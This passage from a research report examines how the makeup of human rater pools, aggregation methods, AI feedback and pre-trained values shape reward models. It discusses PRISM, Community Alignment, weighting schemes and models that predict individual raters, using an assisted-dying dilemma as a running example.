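|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
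| Two-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples, but this is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because averaging worked almost as well and leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does. A majority vote discards how strongly the raters leaned, and losing that information may be why it did worse.

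The comparisons between groups all used the five-point scale and kept every rating, so scale and aggregation can't explain the differences between groups. But Ali and colleagues never varied the group and the method together, for example by training one model on majority votes among women and another on majority votes among men, so the results don't show whether the method enlarges or shrinks those differences.

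Majority voting should widen the gap between the skewed pool and the population on close questions. If three random raters judge the dying father's case, the chance that at least two choose A is 48.8% in the population and 52.4% in the skewed pool. The gap grows from 2.4 points to 3.6 before training begins, and it grows further with more raters per question.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

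Some researchers audit existing reward models, instead of training new models, to find out whose views they match. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues developed a way to compare language models' answers to opinion questions with those of American survey respondents. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, extended the method to seven open reward models. For each survey question, Elle had each reward model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to the percentages of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose each answer, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

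How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM's participants from around the world. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. On the American surveys, the models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

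This result is surprising if the reward models learned from raters like those on Prolific, who are more educated than the public. The method may partly explain it. A reward model that assigns about 50% to each answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.95 for its match with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.60 for its match with a group that splits 90 to 10, whichever answer that group prefers. Such a model would appear to represent groups with strong shared opinions poorly, even if it did not favor the opposing answer.

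Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They took pairs of answers that PRISM participants had scored and counted how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the answer the participant preferred. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 3 to 8 points for location, 4 to 8 for ethnicity, 8 to 16 for religion and usually under 3 for gender.

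The large gaps between religions could partly be due to chance, since some of the religious groups are probably small and the highest and lowest of many noisy figures will be far apart even without a real difference. One reward model had a 10-point gap between religions that was not statistically significant. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group could have a low match because its members asked about more divisive subjects. The gaps between locations are more convincing, since they were statistically significant for eight of the nine models.

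Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of data labellers around the world causes the gaps. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't know who labelled each model's training data. An audit can show that a reward model agrees more with some groups than with others, but tracing this to the rater pool requires knowing who was in it.

They also tried to reduce the gaps directly. They asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then retrained reward models to give these answers more equal scores. For one model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 points to 3.4, but its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 76 to 71. The method also relies on GPT-4o to predict what, say, a Muslim or an elderly person would write.

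### Values from pre-training

Another possible explanation for these patterns is the pretrained language model underneath a reward model, which may already be biased toward some values. Christian and colleagues tested this by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

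Reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, with a medium-sized difference (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before Meta or Google had trained them to follow instructions, so human feedback from the companies' own raters can't be the only cause.

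They then trained their own reward models from both starting models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In other runs, removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, but that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

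The starting model matters again when developers train the final language model, because the penalty keeps the new model close to it. Suppose the starting model gives answer A to the dying father's daughter nine times out of ten. With β = 0.02, training on accurate ratings from a perfectly representative pool multiplies the odds of A by 0.2, from 9 to about 1.8. The trained model would still give A about 64% of the time, even though the reward model scores B higher.

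This evidence makes it harder to infer the makeup of a rater pool from a model's opinions. If several reward models share a leaning, they may have learned it from similar pre-training text rather than from similar raters. But the evidence doesn't show that raters are unimportant. Ali and colleagues trained each of their seven models on both groups' ratings, so the starting model can't account for the differences they found. In the audit by Li and colleagues, two reward models with the same base model but different preference data had different gaps between groups (15 points for religion in one and 10 in the other).

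### Feedback from AI systems

Some developers now have a language model make the comparisons that human raters used to make. Elle lists this method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, alongside RLHF as a standard way to align models. Companies reveal so little about their training that outsiders can't tell how much human rating AI feedback has replaced.

Padmakumar and colleagues wanted to know how much people would disagree about pairs of answers in existing datasets. Hiring raters to judge every pair again was too expensive, so they had Llama 3 produce ten judgments of each. A reward model that took this simulated disagreement into account matched people's estimated preferences somewhat better on prompts with several valid answers, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.63. The researchers caution that evidence is mixed on whether language models can reproduce the variety of human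 preferences.

AI judges seem to favour some of the same traits as human raters, but more strongly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyses 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two experts, two other people and a version of GPT-4. All of them tended to reward the same traits, the experts least strongly and GPT-4 most strongly, perhaps because it followed simpler rules. If this also applied to moral questions, AI feedback could exaggerate a slight leaning among human raters. For example, if people chose A 51.6% of the time and an AI judge chose it 90% of the time, using the judge's choices instead would increase A's lead in the reward model from 0.064 to 2.2.

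AI judges also resemble some groups of people more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares how language models label offensive content with how people labelled it in the 21-country survey by Davani and colleagues. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the models were consistently least similar to annotators who were 18–30, male or from sub-Saharan Africa, and most similar to those who were 30–50, female or from Oceania. When the researchers built the profiles from the survey's own texts, which made the comparison more direct, the closest groups varied from model to model, so the consistent pattern may not be reliable.

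If the pattern is real, a developer who replaced online raters with an AI judge would exchange one skew for another. MTurk workers, for instance, tend to be younger than the public, while the models were least like the youngest annotators. An AI judge would also apply the same leaning to every comparison, much as if one person had labelled the whole dataset.

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of written principles. This makes the traits of crowdworkers matter less and the views of whoever writes the principles matter more. Ali and colleagues object that such methods fix the norms in advance and bypass people's disagreements. The judge also has to interpret the principles. A principle such as "respect the user's autonomy while caring for their wellbeing" could favour either answer about the dying father. Judges built on Llama and Gemma might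 apply it differently, given their preferences for freedom and love, although Christian and colleagues did not test this.

### From a psychological trait to a trained model

No published study appears to measure a psychological trait in raters, train models separately on the judgments of high and low scorers, and compare the results. Existing studies cover only parts of this process. The Big Five analysis by Cercas Curry and colleagues, which they describe as exploratory, covered only raters' labels. *PACIFIC* (2026) concerns personality and preferences in language models, but it starts from 1,000 synthetic examples. The researchers rated how strongly each invented preference expressed each Big Five trait, so the data did not come from a pool of raters whose personalities could influence it.

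Existing figures allow a rough guess at what such a study would find. In the Chinese data on sacrificial dilemmas, support for killing one person to save others rose by about 3 points per standard deviation of psychopathic traits. If researchers split raters at the median, the two halves would differ on the trait by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, and their support for the sacrifice would differ by about 5 points. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, a gap of similar size between men's and women's toxicity judgments changed the trained models' scores by 0.035.

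A realistic skew would be harder to detect. If a pool's average on the trait were half a standard deviation above the population's, the difference would be less than a third of that between the two halves. If the effect of training shrinks in proportion, the models' scores would change by about 0.011. The standard error in Ali and colleagues' comparison of women and men was about the same size, judging by its p-value, so an equally precise experiment would usually miss the effect. To find it, researchers could first compare raters at the extremes of the trait, training models on several separate samples from each end. They would also need test questions on which people are closely divided.

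## Choosing and weighting raters: PRISM and Community Alignment

A developer who expects a skewed rater pool can recruit a fixed number of people from each group (stratified sampling) or, after collecting ratings, give more weight to groups with too few raters (post-stratification). PRISM and Community Alignment, two large datasets, used stratified sampling.

### The PRISM dataset

Early preference data came from very few people. In a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, 28 US-based workers supplied over 80% of the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was designed to include a wider range of people. In late 2023, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Prolific matched two of the samples, 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, to simplified census figures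 for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers capped the number of participants from each country so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample.

Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). The survey included no personality questionnaire.

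The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-scoring model. Because everyone had roughly the same number of conversations, no small group of active raters could dominate the data.

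Participants' scores were fairly consistent. An appendix to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that when participants scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, the median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. The very inconsistent cases that Ghafouri and colleagues examined are therefore exceptions. Participants also disagreed when they asked the same question, such as "Does God exist?", so differences in topic don't explain all the variation.

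The pool is still far from representative of the world's population. About 65% of participants were white and 59% had a degree. All the African workers who met the entry criteria lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants from the Middle East were born in Israel.

Even the census-matched samples needed correcting. The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people, partly because Prolific matches age, gender and ethnicity separately. Kirk and colleagues tried to draw a better-matched sample of 300 from each country's participants. But matching the census would have required 0.83 Black women aged 18–24, and no Asian women aged 45–54 had taken part. They got 230 Americans and 243 Britons, and some groups were still about 7 percentage points too large or too small.

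Kirk and colleagues warn that matching people on recorded characteristics shrinks the sample, which makes it less representative on everything else. Here, cutting the sample from 297 eligible Americans to 230 raises the typical chance error in an unrecorded trait only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.066 standard deviations. Self-selection is a much bigger problem, since online participants scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than laboratory participants on autistic traits.

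### Which model wins, and for whom

Kirk and colleagues used the scores to rank the 21 models, and the ranking depended on who did the scoring. Compared with the ranking from all participants, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 2 7B was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. But PRISM had only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, so chance could explain the seven-place differences. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random from the whole pool, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate.

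A further experiment asked how the choice of raters affects the people who later have to use the winning model. For the United States, the researchers

1. drew a random group of raters, who chose a model by giving it the highest average score;
2. measured how highly the whole American sample had scored that model, and did the same for participants who were not male, not white or under 45;
3. repeated the draw many times to see how good or bad the outcome tended to be.

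PRISM compared seven kinds of rater group: representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Groups drawn only from men also led to worse outcomes for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Representative groups' outcomes had first-order stochastic dominance over theirs, meaning that for any average score, a representative group was at least as likely as an all-male group to choose a model that reached it.

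Groups of 100 white people gave a more awkward result. They led to *better* outcomes for the whole sample than representative groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of the population is white, and that two models receive these average scores:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 70 | 66 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 68 |
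| Whole population | 68 | 66.4 |

X is better by only 1.6 points on average. If random error in the measured gap is typically 3 points, a representative group will choose Y about 30% of the time. White raters see a gap of 4 points, so they choose Y only 9% of the time. Excluding the minority makes the raters more likely to pick X, which is both the majority's favourite and the best model on average, but it lowers the minority's expected score from 62.4 to 60.7. The American sample already had too many white people, which would exaggerate the benefit to "the whole population".

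No model came close to pleasing everyone. On average, American participants chose the most popular model in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four answers. Results for the United Kingdom were similar.

These findings don't establish what would happen in training, because the raters chose between finished models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes training a model on each group's feedback as the ideal experiment, but this was beyond the study's scope. The researchers also could not separate the effect of raters' values from the effect of the topics they discussed. Older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel, so they may have chosen a model because it handled those subjects well, not because it shared their outlook. Differences in how people use the rating scale are less of a concern,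 because the results were similar when the researchers counted choices instead of averaging scores.

### When the answers are all alike

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if the answers they compare don't differ on the issue that divides them. Suppose that in the dying father's case the model produces four answers, all offering to help arrange the death. Raters will choose the clearest or kindest, and the data won't show that they disagree about assisted dying. Even a badly skewed pool would barely affect the result, because raters with and without the trait would choose much the same answers.

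Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each national sample on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. Three were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one in between. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

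The researchers used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance.

Within every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. Differences between countries were small, perhaps because the requests were ordinary. A developer who set quotas by country alone would therefore miss most of the variation in values on this kind of request.

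Language models varied much less. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expression answers. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. When a model produced four answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, since it can change the phrasing without changing the values.

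However, the main analysis of human preferences excludes choices of Llama's default answer, which was the most popular of the four by a wide margin in most countries. Americans chose it 61% of the time, French participants 51% and Indians 35%. It was excluded because it usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave one side two of the four options. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion makes people look less satisfied with existing models than they were. The default may have been popular because it was better written, or because people wanted its values. With those choices included, the results shifted towards self-expression, but many people still preferred survival values.

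### Generating answers that differ

The usual way to get several answers from a model is to ask it the same question several times. Each answer is generated independently, so if the model strongly favors one kind of answer, that kind keeps recurring. Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which a single prompt asks for all the answers: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each answer then depends on the ones before it, so one secular answer makes another less likely. This method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and of those with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although neither value is mentioned in the prompt.

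The researchers then tested whether models could learn from the more varied answers. Using the opening prompts from PRISM, they trained Llama models to favour each of the four kinds of values in turn. They compared each trained model with the original to see which expressed the intended values more strongly. Models trained on independently produced answers won only slightly more often than chance, even when the answers were PRISM's own, which came from 21 models. Models trained on varied answers from just one model won about 70–90% of the comparisons.

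In this test, GPT-4o labelled the training data and judged the results, with no human raters. Using the same judge for both isolates the effect of the answers, as the researchers intended, but human raters would be less consistent. For example, a person who prefers traditional values may still choose the secular answer because it is more useful.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country but, unlike the YouGov survey, not on education or region. In the first round of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see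 how divided people are on a prompt. In PRISM, as in most preference datasets, participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else was assigned to judge the same answers.

The makeup of the pool also matters more when the answers vary. If all four answers to the dying father's daughter take the same side, a pool with too many permissive raters does little harm, but if the answers differ, that pool will push the model towards helping. A developer who adopts the sampling method without balancing the raters could therefore end up with a more skewed model than before.

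The outcome also partly depends on which values the language model selects as "diverse". People with different psychological traits may disagree about things this selection leaves out, such as how much an innocent intention excuses a bad result.

### Weighting a pool after the fact

When recruitment has left a pool unbalanced, post-stratification can restore the balance on paper. The developer calculates the average rating in each group and combines the averages according to the groups' shares of the population:

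post-stratified mean = sum over groups of (population share × group mean).

In the dying father's case, where people with the trait are 10% of the population but supply 30% of the judgments, this restores the population's true figure of 49.2%. An equivalent method is to give each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

with the trait: 0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.33

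without the trait: 0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29.

Unequal weights waste some of the data, because a few people's quirks count for more. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (30 × 0.33² + 70 × 1.29²) ≈ 84.

With 100 raters, the typical random error rises from 5.0 to 5.4 points, while the skew of 2.4 points disappears. This is barely worthwhile, since the total error, random and systematic together, falls only from about 5.5 points to 5.4. With 10,000 raters, the total error falls from 2.5 points to 0.5.

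Weighting loses more precision when a group is underrepresented than when it is overrepresented. If only one of 100 raters had the trait, that person would get a weight of 10 and the effective sample size would fall to about 55. That one person would also represent a tenth of the population. The main argument for stratified sampling is that it avoids this problem by recruiting ten such people at the start.

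### Tests of weighting

Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), from Eckman and colleagues, is a simple way to use such weights in training. In one pool from their simulation, every tweet has six labels from lenient raters and three from strict raters. The two groups are equally common in the population, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each strict rater's label once. The tweet then has twelve labels, split evenly between the groups, but they contain only about as much information as eight independent labels because the copies add nothing new.

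Classifiers trained on the adjusted labels were about as good as classifiers trained on a balanced pool at estimating the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. The adjustment hardly changed yes-or-no accuracy, which the skewed pool had barely reduced. PAIR brought no clear overall improvement for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, though it seemed to help on tweets that 40–60% of raters had flagged, where the choice of raters matters most.

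This test favours PAIR, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated raters differ only in whether they are lenient or strict, and PAIR is given each rater's type. With real raters, a developer might weight by age when the disagreement came from religion. The weights would then reduce precision without removing the skew.

HUMAINE, a public ranking of language models, applies a more elaborate version to real votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. The lead of model *i* over model *j* for a particular rater is

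(θ_i − θ_j) + α × (u_i − u_j),

where θ is a model's general appeal and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. The researchers then combine the groups in line with census weights. Adding separate adjustments means that they don't need enough votes from every combination, such as young Hispanic Republicans. The price is an assumption that being young shifts a Republican's preferences as much as a Democrat's.

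Even this large dataset has few votes per model pair once it is divided by rater group. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), it holds 174,000 votes on 33 models. In an analysis of 15 of those models, Republicans supplied 2,998 votes. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so each pair had about 29 Republican votes on average, which gives its vote share a typical random error of about 9 percentage points.

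Weighting raters by group changes nothing when the groups agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, one of which expressed a particular behavioural trait. Raters chose that action at similar rates across nationalities, ages and sexes, so weighting by those characteristics would hardly move the overall rate. It could still matter for single scenarios, because a group can favour the action more than other groups in some scenarios and less in others, yet have the same average.

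The Moral Machine shows that weighting has limits even when the sample is very large. Visitors to this website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Anyone could take part, and participants were disproportionately young, male and educated. The researchers checked the American results by weighting respondents to match census data, and took the outcome as a sign that the data were reliable. They also warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The warning is sound, because census weights can't correct for the traits that lead people to seek out moral dilemmas about cars.

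### Why psychological traits are harder

The same methods could in principle match a pool to the population on agreeableness, autistic traits or alexithymia. A developer would first need to know how common these traits are in that population. No census records them, so the figures would have to come from a representative survey that used the same questionnaire the raters took, ideally in the same format.

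Short questionnaires cause another problem. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people and not random error. If the trait and the errors both follow bell curves, weighting the pool until its *scores* match the population leaves

remaining skew = (1 − reliability) × original skew.

If a pool is half a standard deviation too high on agreeableness and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, weighting can make the pool's scores match the population's exactly, but the pool will still be 0.2 standard deviations too agreeable. This happens because, in an agreeable pool, someone with an average score is more likely to be an agreeable person who scored low by chance than a disagreeable person who scored high by chance.

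The number of combinations also grows quickly. Splitting each Big Five trait into low, medium and high gives 3⁵ = 243 groups. Adding two sexes and six age bands gives 2,916, nearly twice as many as PRISM had participants. Survey researchers often deal with this by raking, which adjusts the weights until the pool matches the population on each characteristic separately. Raking doesn't require population figures for the combinations, but it doesn't ensure that the weighted pool matches the population on them.

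Weighting on each extra trait also reduces precision. If a trait follows a bell curve and the pool's average is d standard deviations from the population's, weighting multiplies the effective sample size by about exp(−d²). For the 0.64 gap in autistic traits, 1,000 raters would have an effective sample size of about 660. For five unrelated traits that are each off by half a standard deviation, it would be below 300.

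Privacy is another concern. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion and disputes at work, and Kirk and colleagues accept that someone might still identify a participant even though they removed names. Publishing psychopathy scores or autism diagnoses would make identification far more damaging. Some people will also decline to answer questions about such traits, as 6% of PRISM's participants did when asked about ethnicity. When an answer is missing, HUMAINE's model sets the corresponding adjustment to zero, which works only if those who decline have average preferences.

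Finally, weighting by the trait itself should remove more of a skew than demographic weights do, but it may not remove all of it, because people with the same trait score may still differ. For example, solitary people who take online surveys may judge differently from solitary people who don't.

Given these costs, I think it makes sense to weight by a psychological trait only when there is good evidence that the pool is skewed on that trait and that the trait affects the judgments being collected. Few traits meet both conditions so far. Recording a trait is still useful because it lets a developer check whether it meets them.

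### What the pool should match

All these methods take a target population as given. Coyne argues that the right target depends on why the developer is asking raters at all. They may be there to extend the designers' own judgment, to supply evidence or to exercise authority, and each role calls for a different pool:

| Role of the raters | Who should be in the pool | Example of a suitable question |
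|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? |
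| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? |

How many raters should have psychopathic traits depends on this choice. Designers who want raters to copy their own judgments have no reason to match the public's level of these traits. People high in callousness may be poor judges of whether an insult will hurt someone, so a developer who wants to predict that could reasonably leave them out. But if the aim is to learn what a community thinks, leaving them out biases the answer. And if raters have authority because they represent the public, callous people are entitled to their share of the votes, just as they are in an election.

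Autistic traits raise the opposite issue. Coyne notes that people outside a group often fail to anticipate what will harm its members. To find these harms, a developer needs a diverse pool with enough autistic raters, even if that exceeds their share of the population. AUTALIC gave extra weight to raters with more autistic traits for a similar reason. Exact proportions matter more when raters speak for the public, though Coyne adds that small minorities may then deserve some guaranteed influence.

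The dying father's case has no answer that raters could look up. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne thinks it can be appropriate to rely on the designers' judgment or the public's authority, but not to treat raters as evidence of the right answer. A company could therefore openly choose answer A or B itself and take responsibility for the choice. If it says that the public decided, it needs a pool of raters that justifies that claim.

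The idea that raters have authority is the most contested part of the scheme. One objection is that raters report a belief rather than make a decision, because they are asked which answer is more helpful or harmful. Coyne replies that many questions are so open that answering them amounts to deciding, especially when raters only say which answer they prefer. Another objection is that the designers hire the raters, write the instructions and can ignore the results. The reply is that an organization can create a body and bind itself to that body's decisions, as governments do with independent agencies.

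That second reply works only if the company binds itself. Coyne concedes that such consent is seldom explicit, and warns that a company could present its own choices as the public's and so appear less responsible for any harm. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in PRISM as "thin" because they could collect people's views but couldn't give them any power over deployed models.

The lack of random selection is a further obstacle because, on this account, a representative pool gets its authority from everyone having had a chance of being chosen. PRISM's participants volunteered, and quotas for age, gender and ethnicity don't turn volunteers into a random sample. A company that wanted to make the stronger claim would have to invite people at random, as courts do for juries, and persuade most of them to take part.

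The company would also have to decide which public to invite. The daughter lives somewhere that allows assisted dying, but the same model will answer people in countries that forbid it. The majority could differ depending on whether raters match the world's population, the company's users or the people of her country, and Coyne's three roles don't determine which of these communities has the right to decide. In PRISM's experiment with white raters, the pool that was best for people on average was worse for the minority. The company can use statistics to describe that trade-off, but it still has to decide whether to accept it.

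Some of these conflicts arise only because a developer wants one verdict for everyone. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment for each quality from a pool suited to it, so that specialists check medical content while a cross-section of the public judges offensiveness. This costs more, and the developer must still decide how much each quality counts when the judgments conflict. It would at least prevent the common contradiction of recruiting people for their different views and then removing those who disagree with the majority.

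## Predicting individual raters from their traits and past answers

With recruitment quotas and weights, developers decide whose judgments count before they train a model. They can instead train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new text, then choose which raters' predicted judgments to combine.

### Simulated juries

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind for moderating online comments. It learned from a dataset of 107,620 social media comments that about 17,000 Americans had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

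A moderator who wants a verdict on a new comment chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then

1. draws twelve raters from the dataset who fit the description;
2. predicts how each of them would rate the comment, and averages the twelve predictions;
3. repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages, so that a few odd juries have little influence.

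A language model first turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system learns a similar list for each group, such as women or conservatives, and for each rater. A network adapted from recommender systems, which predict, for example, a viewer's opinion of a film, combines these lists into a predicted rating. The group lists help because most people rated only about 20 comments. The rater's own list captures how that person differs from others in the same groups.

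A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed individual ratings of new comments by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater codes as well reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With both additions, these errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

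Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate communities on Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. Compared with the people who rated a typical comment in the dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Most of these comments had divided the original raters more than usual.

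The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of changing the jury, because the prediction method changed too. In another test, Gordon and colleagues used the ten people who had rated a comment as its jury. The jury model missed their average rating by 0.27 and the standard classifier by 0.41, so the two methods can disagree even when the jury's makeup is unchanged. A fairer comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that mirror the dataset.

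The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the dying father's case, 60% of people with the trait and 48% of everyone else prefer answer A, so expected support on a twelve-person jury is 48% plus 1 point for each juror with the trait. A jury that matches the population would have about one such juror, which gives 49%. A majority for A requires three. This result would show a developer that the verdict depends heavily on who is on the jury.

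The jurors still come from the original rater pool, so choosing them by demographics has the same weakness as post-stratification. A moderator who asks for two Black women gets predictions for Black women who signed up for paid online tasks.

### What a model can know about a rater

Models of individual raters use three kinds of information: group membership or trait scores, a learned code for each rater, and examples of the rater's past answers. A simple version adds up three parts:

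score = shared part + trait part + individual part.

The shared part depends only on the text, so it is the same for every rater. The trait part adjusts for recorded facts about the rater (covariates). The individual part covers whatever else is distinctive about that rater's judgments.

Suppose the shared part gives answer A a lead of −0.08 over answer B, which corresponds to 48% support. The trait adds 0.49, so a rater with the trait has a 60% predicted probability of choosing A. But one rater with the trait has opposed hastening death in nearly all her past answers, which gives her an individual part of −1.5 and lowers her predicted probability to 25%.

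For someone who supplied no training data, the model may have to do without the individual part:

| Information | Rater in the training data | New rater with no past answers | New rater with some past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups or trait scores | Give the trait part | Give the trait part, if the model has learned a pattern that holds for other people | Same as with no past answers |
| Learned code | Gives the individual part, and can absorb the trait part | Gives nothing, because no code exists yet | Gives the individual part after further training |
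| Examples of past answers | Give an estimate of the individual part | Give nothing | Give an estimate without further training |

A rater code can capture the effect of a rater's traits because the reason a person is strict doesn't affect the prediction. If conservatives rate swearing as more offensive, each conservative rater's code will reflect this, even if nobody asked about politics. A model with good codes may therefore gain nothing from demographics or traits, even though these influence the ratings.

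### Whether demographics add anything

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on part of the same toxicity dataset, with 5,002 raters who had each rated about 22 comments. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each rater. They added layers shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned raters to these groups at random.

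The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or the random groups. For men, for example, the F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy, where 100 is perfect) was 68.0 with the basic model, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. The study's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

The drop from 0.90 to 0.81 in jury learning came from a different comparison, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gordon and colleagues added group information to a model that had no information about the raters, while Orlikowski and colleagues added it to a model that already accounted for each rater's habits.

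Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues later trained Llama 3 on five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025). Together, the datasets contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both. When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference.

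When the test covered only new raters, identifying numbers and demographics each improved predictions negligibly at most. This is unsurprising for the identifying numbers, which are uninformative for raters who weren't in the training data. But demographics should have helped if the model had learned how age or education affects ratings.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had seemed useful mainly because they improved predictions for raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for raters who shared a common combination.

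The same thing may have inflated the benefit of group information in jury learning. Six characteristics alone divide the toxicity dataset's raters into about 2,500 combinations, with roughly seven raters in each. Gordon and colleagues used more than six, so some of their groups may have identified individual raters.

### Gains from demographic-aware experts

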